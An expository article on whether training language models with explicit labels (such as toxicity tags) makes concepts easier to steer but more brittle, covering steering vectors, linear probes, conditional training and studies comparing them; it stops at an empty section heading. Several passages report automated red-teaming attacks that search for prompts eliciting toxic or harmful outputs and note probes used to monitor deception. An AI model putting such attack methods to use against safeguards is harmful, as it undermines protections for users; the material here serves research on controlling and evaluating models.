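# Does Training with Explicit Labels Make a Model's Concepts Easier to Steer but More Brittle?

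## Concepts, labels, steering and brittleness

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. As it learns, it comes to represent many properties of text, such as the topic, the writing style, or whether the writer is being abusive. Researchers call these properties concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be recognised across different contexts, whether or not it matches a category people have a word for. Toxicity, meaning insults, threats and slurs, is a convenient example because people have a word for it and developers often want less of it.

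A model can learn a concept with or without explicit labels, which are training signals that indicate whether the concept is present. For example, it may learn toxicity as an unlabelled concept from ordinary data because the concept helps with the main training task. Labelling takes effort, since a person or a classifier has to assign the labels, but it may make the concept easier to find inside the model and easier to turn up or down. The model may also come to rely on the label, and then misbehave when the label is absent or when new text no longer resembles the labelled text.

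### How a model picks up a concept nobody labelled

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "He is the". After those words, "king" should get a fair share of the probability and "of" almost none.

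Nothing in this procedure mentions toxicity, yet toxicity matters to it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, make the point with a model that has to guess whether it is reading Wikipedia or Reddit. The same formula works for toxic and harmless text:

P(next token | text so far) = P(next token | text so far, toxic) × P(toxic | text so far) + P(next token | text so far, harmless) × P(harmless | text so far)

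Suppose the next word is an insult with probability 0.30 in toxic text and 0.01 in harmless text. If a friendly opening puts the chance of toxicity at 0.1, the model should give an insult a probability of 0.039. If a few hostile sentences raise the chance of toxicity to 0.9, that probability rises to 0.271. A model that can tell the two situations apart predicts better, and training rewards only better prediction. This is how language models learn a vast array of concepts from next-token prediction alone, as Wang, Mallinar and colleagues put it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026).

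The model keeps track of such things in its hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer. Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, has 32 layers and 3,072 numbers in each hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer adds to this list instead of replacing it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

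Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small network that works on each token separately, transforms the information already there. The hidden state is a running total of their outputs, so what one layer writes can remain available to all later layers.

### Concepts as directions

A hidden state of 3,072 numbers is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so the further a hidden state lies along the toxicity direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as toxic. If the hypothesis is right, one can measure how strongly the model represents a concept by projecting the hidden state onto the concept's direction, and change that strength by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction.

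The hypothesis is a useful approximation. Its strong version says that every concept is a direction, but Lee and colleagues list counterexamples that include the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute, so they propose that any such claim should name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. A space of *d* dimensions also holds at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, point out that if a model represents more independent concepts than that, some must overlap, and pushing on one moves others. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes cases where a direction's meaning changes, so that the same push has very different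 effects at different points in a dialogue.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers (all the figures here are invented). A researcher feeds the model three toxic comments and records the hidden states (4, 3), (5, 1) and (6, 2). Three harmless comments give (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). The toxic mean is (5, 2) and the harmless mean is (1, 1). Subtracting one from the other gives a steering vector, a direction that one can add to hidden states to strengthen or weaken the concept:

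v = (5, 2) − (1, 1) = (4, 1)

v is calculated from means, rather than from one toxic comment and one harmless one, because any two comments also differ in topic, length and much else. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that averaging over many samples removes variation unrelated to the target. This works only if the two groups match in other respects. If all the toxic comments came from a gaming forum, v would point partly towards gaming, and averaging more of them would not fix that.

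The same vector can classify a new comment. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) projects hidden states onto the line through the two means to measure how well the groups separate. Here, the projection of a hidden state (x, y) is proportional to 4x + y. The midpoint between the means, (3, 1.5), gives 13.5, which can serve as the threshold. A new comment with the hidden state (4, 2) gives 18, so it counts as toxic.

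A straight line divides the six original comments without error, with the toxic ones at 19, 21 and 26 on one side and the harmless ones at 1, 6 and 8 on the other. Linear separability measures how well such a line divides the groups. In a real model, the line becomes a flat boundary in thousands of dimensions, and the groups may overlap.

A linear probe is a classifier of this form, except that the researcher fits the weights (here 4 and 1) and the threshold to examples instead of calculating them from the means. Fitting a probe requires labelled examples but doesn't change the model, so a probe can detect a concept that the model learned without labels.

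To steer the new comment away from toxicity, the researcher subtracts a multiple α of v from its hidden state. With α = 0.5,

(4, 2) − 0.5 × (4, 1) = (2, 1.5)

which scores 9.5 and lies on the harmless side. The model carries on computing from the altered state, and if the direction matters to its output, the next words should be milder. Adding the vector would have the opposite effect. The strength needs care: α = 3 gives (−8, −1), a long way from anything that real text produced, and large values can wreck the structure of the hidden states on which the later layers depend. A probe's weights can take the place of v, as in one of the methods in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), and researchers compare these and other recipes on benchmarks such as AxBench. Steering in the broad sense covers any way of raising or lowering a concept in the output at run time, so setting a label in the input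 counts as well.

### Why detecting a concept does not show that the model uses it

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that developers increasingly use linear probes to monitor toxicity and deception. A model's monitorability is how reliably an observer can tell from its hidden states or outputs that a concept is present. A good probe score is evidence of monitorability, but not evidence that the concept affects what the model writes.

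*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network in which a probe can read a value that has no effect on the output. The network takes three numbers and computes three hidden values: the sum of the first two inputs, the sum of all three, and the third input alone. Its output is the second hidden value plus the other two multiplied by zero. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the sum of the first two inputs perfectly from the first hidden value, but changing that value from 5 to 100 leaves the output at 9.

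The same could be true of toxicity. If the later layers of the two-number model read only the second number, a probe on the first would still sort all six comments correctly, but editing the first number would change nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the formation of a representation from its use. Probing gives evidence about formation, but testing use requires an intervention. The researcher can add the direction and look for a change in the output, or erase it from the hidden state and see what the model can no longer do. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after an erasure does not prove that the model ignored the information, since it may have used a redundant copy elsewhere. Conversely, adding the direction may change behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use for the concept.

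Probes can also mislead researchers about concept formation, because a flexible enough probe may memorise which words carry which label. Researchers usually check for this with a control task, in which they give each word a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and subtract its score from the first probe's. The difference, called selectivity, is a better measure of what the hidden states hold. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, suggests using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter to a concept, and using interventions to confirm them.

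### Where a label can go

Developers have put labels in six kinds of place. With toxicity as the concept, they look like this:

- In the text. A tag such as "toxic" or "harmless" precedes each passage, and the model learns to predict the passage given the tag. This is conditional training. At run time the user writes the tag for the kind of text they want.
- In a separate input channel. The label enters through its own part of the network. In the design of Castillo and colleagues, the part that writes text can read this channel but cannot alter it.
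- On fixed dimensions or weights. Developers reserve some of the numbers in the hidden state for the concept and add an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that penalises any gap between those numbers and the label. Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, reserve 16 of Phi-3-Mini's 3,072. A related approach reserves a portion of the weights.
- In a bottleneck. The model's prediction has to pass through a layer of named concepts, toxicity among them. The values in that layer may carry more than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage.
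- In a context marker. During training, an instruction such as "you write abusive replies" accompanies the toxic examples, so that the model ties the behaviour to the instruction. Developers then leave the instruction out at run time.
- In the output. The model itself has to write "toxic" or "harmless" next to its answer, where a person or a program can read it.

What the model learns depends on where the label is placed. If the label is in the input, training encourages the model to use the information that a passage is toxic, but puts less pressure on it to detect toxicity itself. If the label is a target, on fixed dimensions or in the output, the model must detect toxicity to match it, but that objective doesn't require the model to use the result when it writes. The reserved numbers might then be readable but have no effect, like the first hidden value in Geiger and colleagues' network.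 Ye and Cui train both abilities by first supplying the correct values, so that the model can learn to use them, and then making the model produce the values itself.

### What "brittle" can mean

Brittleness is the loss of steering, detection or correct behaviour when something changes but the concept stays the same. It covers five kinds of failure with different causes, and a model may have one without another.

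The label may be missing at run time. If every training passage had a label, the model never had to infer toxicity from the words alone, and unlabeled text is a new kind of input. A common precaution is label dropout, which hides the label in part of the training data so that the model also learns to work without it.

Surrounding text may weaken the effect of the label. In the formula above, whoever writes the context controls the model's estimate that the text is toxic. Ideally, supplying the label "harmless" removes that estimate from the calculation, and the chance of an insult falls from 0.271 to 0.01 however hostile the conversation has been. But the probability of the next token given the text and the label still depends on the text. Hostile conversations labeled "harmless" may also have been rare in training, leaving the model few examples to learn from. A tag placed among the other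 tokens is also only one more piece of evidence, so a long run of abuse can outweigh it.

The data may shift, as when a model learns to detect toxicity from public forum comments and is then used on private messages, new slang or another language. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind but fails when conditions change. A model that detects toxicity by swear words has learned a shortcut. It passes every test on the old forum, but when the data shifts it flags friendly banter and misses a polite threat.

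Cues that resemble the label may trigger the behaviour. If training linked abusive replies to the instruction "you write abusive replies", a user who quotes that sentence, or asks for a villain's dialogue in similar words, may get abuse that nobody intended.

Finally, the concept may depend on a single location. Ye and Cui argue that when training reliably supplies a concept at one fixed place, a second copy elsewhere wastes capacity, and the model gradually loses it. This makes steering easier because there is only one place to change and no backup copy to counteract the change. But one wrong value can also do a lot of damage. In the two-number example, the first number carries most of the toxicity score, so setting it to zero lowers the score of the comment at (4, 2) from 18 to 2, well within the harmless range, even though the comment's text is unchanged.

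Only a model trained with labels can fail because a label is missing or a lookalike cue is present. A concept learned without labels can also fail when the context contradicts it, when the data shift, or when it depends on a single location. Finding one of these last three failures in a labelled model therefore does not show that the label caused it. Showing that requires a comparison with a similar model trained without labels.

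## Setting up the comparison and measuring concepts learned without labels

Measuring the effect of labels requires two models that differ only in whether they were trained with labels. Few published comparisons meet this condition. The labelled model often also has a different architecture, more examples of the concept or a better method of control, and any of these could explain the result.

### Four matched models

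A sound design needs at least four models with the same architecture and parameter count, trained on the same passages in the same order. One model gets no labels, one gets a correct label with every passage, one gets those same labels shuffled at random across the passages, and one gets correct labels but with the labels dropped from, say, a third of the passages.

The shuffled model controls for what adding labels changes besides the information available in training. A tag in the text takes up tokens, an auxiliary loss affects the weight updates, and a separate input channel adds parameters. The shuffled model is trained with the same changes, and "toxic" appears in its training data just as often, but its labels carry no information about the passages. If only the correct labels improve steering, the information in them is responsible, whereas an improvement from both correct and shuffled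 labels must come from something else that adding labels changes.

A partial shuffle can test whether the model learned the source of the passages rather than the labeled concept. Suppose most of the toxic passages come from one gaming forum. If we shuffle the labels within each source, they still correlate with whether a passage comes from the forum, but they carry no further information about whether it is toxic. Training a model on these labels shows how much of the apparent control over toxicity is really control over forum style.

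The dropout model helps to explain failures when the label is missing. If the fully labelled model fails without its label and the dropout model does not, the cause is that the fully labelled model was never trained on unlabelled text, which is easy to fix. If both fail, either the dropout rate was too low or the models depend on the label in a way that dropout does not fix.

All four models then undergo the same tests with and without the label. The unlabelled model is included because a tag such as "harmless" may make its output milder simply through the word's ordinary meaning. Only an improvement beyond that effect can be attributed to training with labels.

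Researchers should also try more than one kind of control. They can use the same examples to compute a separate steering vector for each of the four models, since models trained separately do not share directions. Comparing the vectors' effects shows whether the labels changed how the model represents the concept. To find out what a developer would gain in practice, researchers can compare the models using the control that works best for each. A labelled model could perform better in this practical comparison but no differently with steering vectors, which would mean that the labels added a convenient way to control the concept without changing its representation much.

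A published study can be useful without meeting all of these conditions. For instance, Castillo and colleagues compare a 400-million-parameter version of their model with an unlabelled control that matches it in size and training recipe, which rules out several rival explanations.

### Comparing at equal fluency

Almost any steering method will produce more of a concept if the quality of the text is ignored. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tried to make models write about particular subjects, such as carrots. Under one method, a three-billion-parameter model repeatedly produced "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which would get full marks from a judge that checked only whether the text was about carrots.

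A fair comparison therefore varies the steering strength for each model, records the concept score and fluency at every setting, and compares concept scores at equal fluency. If one model reaches a score of 1.2 while staying fluent and another reaches 1.3 only when its text becomes repetitive, the first is more steerable.

Many studies measure fluency by perplexity, which is high when a second language model assigns the text low probability. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* combines perplexity with how strongly a concept appears in the text, in a measure called the perplexity-normalised effect size. Macocco and colleagues give a reason to be wary of using perplexity this way. Across 48 combinations of model and method, they found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and fluency ratings from a large language model acting as judge. Repetitive text is easy to predict,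 so a string that repeated the word "carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while the fluent question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had one of 50.3.

The type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words, did much better, with a correlation of 0.81. It works because steering damaged the text mainly through repetition, so it might miss subtler damage. The judge's ratings agreed substantially with human readers' ratings on fluency, and more closely on whether the concept was present. A judge plus a check for repetition is probably the best affordable combination for now.

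### Share kept and score kept

Suppose a study has done all this and now switches its data from public forum comments to private messages. The scores below are invented. They range from 0 to 2, and higher scores mean better steering at equal fluency.

| Model | Forum comments | Private messages | Lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| Labelled | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |

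The labelled model has lost six times as much and kept a smaller share, so it is more brittle by both measures. It is still more steerable, at 0.9 against 0.5, and would have fallen behind only if it had kept less than a third of its original score. A paper could accurately report these results under the title "Labels make steering fragile" or "Labels improve steering even on new data".

For a developer who wants the mildest possible output on private messages, the final scores matter most, and they favour the labelled model. The drop in score from forum comments to private messages matters more to someone who tests on forum comments and then relies on the result. If an application needs a score of at least 1.0, the labelled model passes that test but falls short on private messages after release. The unlabelled model fails the test, so it is not deployed.

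The share kept is also misleading when the starting score is small. A concept that steering barely affects, with a score of 0.05 before and after, has kept 100% of its steering but is useless. Measurement error also makes the share unreliable. If every score in the table could be off by 0.1, the unlabelled model could have kept between 57% and 120% of its steering, and the labelled model between 50% and 71%. These ranges overlap, although the final scores remain clearly apart.

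The share of its effect that steering keeps also depends on the models' scores without steering. If both models score 0.2 unsteered, steering adds 0.4 to the unlabelled model's score before the change and 0.3 after it, so it keeps 75% of its effect. On the labelled model, steering adds 1.3 before and 0.7 after, so it keeps 54%. Readers can work out whichever figure they need if a study reports the steered and unsteered scores before and after the change, but not if it reports only a percentage.

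### How unlabelled concepts become steerable

The unlabelled model's steerability changes during training, so the baseline for such a comparison depends on the checkpoint. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked steerability through the training of CrystalCoder, an open model with seven billion parameters. They took a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and lightly fine-tuned each one on dialogue. For each emotion, they ran pairs of short scenarios through the model, one evoking that emotion and one evoking another, and subtracted the hidden states of the last token. They used the direction along which these differences varied most as the steering vector. They then added the vector to the model's hidden states and had ChatGPT rate how angry, fearful or sad the output was.

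Steering for anger had almost no effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. The hidden states changed at about the same time. They aligned little with the anger direction in any layer before 48% of training, but strongly in the upper layers after 68%. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later, and steering them never worked as well. Steering towards correct answers on factual and commonsense questions lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones.

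The model could write angrily on request well before a steering vector could make it do so. A model can therefore use an unlabelled concept long before this kind of steering works on it. Researchers who train small models only briefly may test the unlabelled one during this period and conclude that labels are necessary, when more training would have made the concept steerable. Labels might make a concept steerable earlier without making it more steerable in the end, so separating these two effects requires testing at several checkpoints.

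She and colleagues worked with two model families of about the same size, and many things improve together during training, so the timing alone does not show that better separation causes better steering. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) kept the models fixed and compared concepts instead. They used six instruction-tuned models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. For every dataset and layer, they made a steering vector from the difference between two means, as in the two-dimensional example above. They defined steerability as a slope, the rise in the model's preference for the desired answer over the undesired one per unit of steering strength.

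Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (length of the steering vector)² / (total variance of the positive group + total variance of the negative group)

In the two-dimensional example, the vector (4, 1) has a squared length of 17. The toxic and harmless comments each have a sample variance of 1 in both numbers, so each group's total variance is 2, and the ratio is 17/(2 + 2) = 4.25. If the comments in each group lay twice as far from their mean, the variances would quadruple and the ratio would fall to about 1.1, even though the steering vector would be the same.

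The correlation between this ratio and steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the six models and was 0.76 when pooled, which corresponds to a little over half of the variation in steerability. When Bhattarai and Alhanai removed differences between datasets, the correlation stayed at 0.74, but the rank correlation dropped to 0.56. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) reports a similar pattern for 36 datasets on a single Llama model. Behaviours whose positive and negative examples separated better along the steering direction were also more reliable to steer. Reliability is worth measuring alongside the average effect, because on some prompts steering has no effect or pushes the output the wrong way.

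Separation may predict steering because well-separated groups are a sign that the steering vector points in the right direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states from a known concept direction plus a random mixture of other features, then calculated the steering vector as they would for a real model. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely that vector pointed along the true direction. The ratio was only weakly related to the number of other features present, and unrelated to how much the features overlapped.

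All of this evidence comes from comparing concepts within finished models, or one model at different stages of training, so it doesn't show that training a model to separate the groups better would make it easier to steer. An auxiliary loss could push toxic and harmless text far apart on dimensions that the later layers don't use, which would raise the signal-to-noise ratio without affecting the output. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steering on multiple-choice answers and did not test fluency in free-form text, so steering a well-separated concept might still reduce text quality more than its slope suggests.

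### More examples instead of labels

Developers can make a concept more prominent in training by labelling it or by including more text that contains it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on more toxic text would be easier to make harmless. It is the most informative study of an unlabelled concept for this comparison, partly because it also includes two models trained with written toxicity labels.

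Their reasoning starts from the overlap between directions that arises when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature i = the maximum, over all other features j, of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1, so the value ranges from 0, when a direction is at right angles to all others, to 1, when it coincides with another. If the toxicity direction is at 60 degrees to a direction for informal style, their overlap is 0.5, and each unit of steering against toxicity also removes half a unit of informality. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions are as entangled as identical ones.

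Li and colleagues first measured entanglement in a toy transformer whose hidden states had only four numbers. The training data came from three random generators that used the same four symbols in different patterns, which gave the model twelve features to fit into four dimensions. However the model arranges them, at least one feature must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. They then made one generator rare and increased its share of the data in steps, training ten models at each step. The rare generator's features began with higher entanglement than the rest, but as its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

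By analogy, a model trained on carefully filtered text may represent toxicity in a space shared with more common concepts, so that steering against toxicity also disrupts those concepts. To test this on real text, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Every version got the same clean web text from C4, a filtered collection. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, so that these made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They trained each version twice from different random starting points.

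They then fitted a linear probe to each of the model's attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, using texts that people had rated as toxic or not. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none. This gain was small, but the model with 4chan data also had more heads with very high accuracy. Those heads matter more than the average because their steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts only the 30 selected heads.

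Without steering, the models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan data rose from 0% to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model. The probe results do not explain this low point, because Li and colleagues compared probe accuracy only at 0% and 25%. The models' ability to recognise toxic text when asked does not explain it either, since it kept improving past 10% while steering got worse.

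The table gives the main results. An automatic rating service scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise is a rough sign of damage.

| Training and control | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no control | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
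| Clean data, prompting | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean data, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean data, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Written labels (MEDA) | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| Written labels (INST) | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| 10% toxic data, no control | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, prompting | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
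| 10% toxic data, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Weak steering lowered the Toxigen score from 49.5 to 16.3 for the model trained with 10% toxic data, but only from 41.4 to 36.3 for the clean model. The model that started out more toxic therefore ended up less toxic than the clean one. The benefit also appeared with direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, which brought the score on Real Toxicity Prompts to 13.0 for the model with 10% toxic data and 29.7 for the clean model.

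A concept learned without labels can be easy to steer and still fail under adversarial prompts. Li and colleagues also tested the unlabelled model with an automated attack that uses full access to a model to search for prompts that elicit harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attack still succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests, compared with 46% for the clean model with the same steering.

MEDA and INST both add toxicity labels to the training text, MEDA as a numerical score and INST as a sentence. At test time, the prompt includes the label for harmless text. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) reported that MEDA cut the probability of toxic output by 54% and INST by 61%. Li and colleagues found that both did well on Toxigen but hardly improved on the uncontrolled clean model on Real Toxicity Prompts. The model with 10% toxic data and weak steering beat both methods on both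 tests and had a lower loss.

The comparison changes too many things at once to show that more examples work better than labels. The winning model trained on added 4chan posts, while MEDA and INST annotate a corpus without adding toxic text to it. If the labelled models trained on clean text alone, nearly all their labels will have marked harmless passages, and a model can learn very little from a label that almost never changes. The method of control also differs, since the winning model was steered by editing its hidden states and the labelled models by a phrase in the prompt. Nobody steered the labelled models through their hidden states, or labelled the 4chan posts. The "unlabelled" model also needed labels, though only after training, because finding the heads and directions to steer takes examples already marked as toxic or harmless.

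The same table allows a more even comparison, because the clean model with medium steering has a loss of 2.72, almost the same as MEDA at 2.71 and INST at 2.73. At that loss, training with labels gives lower toxicity on Toxigen (22.0 and 19.0 against 28.3), while the steering vector gives lower toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts (20.4 against 28.3 and 30.1). Neither approach is clearly ahead on this evidence, though either test alone would have made one look better.

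Without a model trained on shuffled labels, it is unclear how much of the effect of MEDA and INST comes from the information in the labels. It is also unclear how the MEDA and INST models behave without the harmless label in the prompt, since Li and colleagues report results only with it. Filling both gaps would take modest compute. Each Olmo-1B model took under 12 hours to train on 16 graphics processors, so training four matched models three times each would take less than six days on the same hardware.

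### Choosing a strong baseline

Even if the models are well matched, the result depends on how skilfully the researchers steer the model trained without labels. A steering vector is the obvious method, but it may be a poor choice. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of control on equal terms. It uses two instruction-tuned Gemma models and 500 concepts for each layer tested, with 144 training examples per concept. Another language model wrote the half of the examples that contain the concept, and the other half are the Gemma model's own answers, given without any special instruction. Each method then had to bring the concept into answers to ordinary user requests.

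A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, addressed the request, and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and an answer with a 0 on any of them gets 0 overall, so a method can't score well by just repeating "carrots". Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each method on half of the requests and measured its score on the other half, so that no method's score was inflated by a strength that happened to suit the requests it was chosen on.

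| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The detection score is the probability that a random example with the concept ranks above a random example without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Asking the model for the concept beat every steering vector, and its lead was even wider on the larger Gemma model. Outperforming a difference between means is therefore a low standard for a labelled model, and its makers still have to show that the label does more than a well-written request.

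In the table, probes and differences between means detect concepts equally well, yet the probes' directions steer less than half as effectively. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that better-separated concepts steer better when the method is fixed, but Wu and colleagues compared methods on the same concepts and found that a direction that separates the examples well may still steer poorly. A study of labels should therefore not report improved probe accuracy as if it were improved steering.

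Prompting is not always the best baseline. Macocco and colleagues tested both adding and removing a concept. Prompting and fine-tuning beat steering vectors at increasing a concept, as on AxBench, but all three steering methods they tested beat prompting and fine-tuning at reducing toxicity. The clean model of Li and colleagues fits this pattern on one of its two tests. On Real Toxicity Prompts, an instruction to be respectful left its score almost unchanged, while weak steering lowered it from 31.2 to 24.8. A comparison on toxicity that omits steering vectors may therefore leave out the strongest alternative to explicit labels.

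Instruction tuning and model size also affect how well steering works. Macocco and colleagues tested four language models, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. Steering the tuned versions towards a subject, such as carrots, barely worked. They answered the request fluently but left the subject out. Steering away from toxicity still had some effect on them, though less than on the base versions. Larger models also tended to be harder to steer. If a study compares a steered instruction-tuned model with a base model trained with labels, the difference may therefore come from the instruction tuning. AxBench used only instruction-tuned models, which may be one reason its steering vectors did so poorly.

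Yet even that resistance depends partly on technique. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested steering on 512 concepts, including moods, fears, personas and fields of expertise. To obtain a vector, they compared the model's hidden states on prompts that began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" with those on prompts that did not. Earlier work had taken the hidden state from a token near the end of the prompt. With that choice, steering succeeded for 49.3% of the concepts on a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

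The best token to take the hidden state from varied with the concept. The marker that opens the assistant's turn worked for 74.5% of the fears, while the token two places later worked for only 10.3%. For moods, the later token was better, at 99.0% against 72.5%. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore used, at each layer, the token that attends most to the added instruction, which raised the overall rate to 78.2%. Because the same instruction affects some prompts far more than others, they then replaced the yes-or-no targets used to fit the vector with graded ones. The complete method reached about 95%. The model was the same throughout, so hundreds of concepts that had seemed unsteerable could be steered with a better method.

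A weak baseline can make labels look better than they are. Suppose developers could steer 70% of the concepts in a labelled version of this model. That would be 21 percentage points more than with the older recipe on the unlabelled model, but 8 points less than with a better choice of token on that same model. Researchers who spend far more time refining the labelled model than the steering vector will tend to find that labels help. They can reduce this bias by giving the labelled model and the steering vector the same search over layers, tokens and strengths, choosing the settings on one set of prompts and reporting the scores on another.

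## Writing the label into the training text

The simplest way to train with labels is to write them into the text. This needs no change to the model's design, and anyone can set the label at run time by typing it. The main weakness is that when nobody supplies the label, the model must infer the same information from the rest of the text, which it may have had too little training to do.

### How conditional training works

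With toxicity as the concept, conditional training has four steps:

1. A classifier scores each passage, or each sentence, for toxicity.
2. A program compares the score with a threshold and writes a tag, such as "good" or "bad", in front of the passage.
3. The model trains on the tagged text by ordinary next-token prediction.
4. At run time, the developer puts "good" in front of the prompt, and the model continues from there.

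The toxic text stays in the training data. The model still learns from it, but it learns to expect abuse after "bad" and civil text after "good". In symbols, an ordinary model learns P(text), while a conditional model learns

P(text | label) = the product, over all tokens, of P(token | earlier tokens, label)

The label affects every prediction, including the first, when the model has no other text to go on.

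Developers differ on whether the model should also learn to predict the tag. *Step 3.5 Flash*, a 2026 report on a large open model, describes a training run that used both approaches. A line before each training example gave its content type, language, domain and source. The model first learned to predict this line along with the text, and later only to use it when predicting the text.

### From source codes to toxicity tags

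In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text from many sources. They began every training sequence with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. These labels took almost no effort to collect. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a horror scene under the code "Horror" and a product review under "Reviews".

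The codes also work in reverse. To find out which source a text resembles, one can compute its probability under each code:

P(code | text) is proportional to P(text | code) × P(code)

A model trained for control can therefore double as a detector, at the cost of running the text once per code.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the method to toxicity. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens, using an automatic classifier to tag each sentence as good or bad. Tagging sentences worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. Across 4,096 samples from each model, average toxicity was 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for the model trained with tags when its text began with the "good" tag, a thirteenfold reduction. The model trained with tags was also slightly better at predicting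 the last word of a passage, so the tags had not reduced its general ability.

The same classifier assigned the tags and scored the results, so some of the improvement may reflect the classifier's errors. The ordinary model also wasn't steered in any way, not even by an instruction. The experiment shows that tags work, but Li and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing written labels with steering vectors, and neither method clearly did better.

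Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that provoke toxic replies, building on its most successful attempts over ten rounds. The conditional model stayed up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one, but its average toxicity rose over the rounds without levelling off, so hostile prompts can partly override the tag.

Tagging the training data from the start worked better than adding tags late. When Korbak and colleagues tagged only the last half or the last tenth of the data, the models ended up more toxic than the one trained with tags throughout. In the same comparison on leaks of personal information, the attacker needed ten rounds to push the model with tags throughout to the score that a model with late tags reached after one.

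SteerLM applied conditional training to the fine-tuning of chat assistants, using numerical ratings on several attributes instead of a single tag. In the version described in *HelpSteer* (2023), a 13-billion-parameter model learns to predict nine ratings for a reply and then annotates a dataset with them. A 70-billion-parameter model learns to write each reply given the request and the ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that this procedure doesn't check whether a reply written for a given rating would earn it. SteerLM 2.0 adds a check by having the model write several replies to each request, then further trains it to favor those that better match the requested ratings.

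### Keeping the model usable without a label

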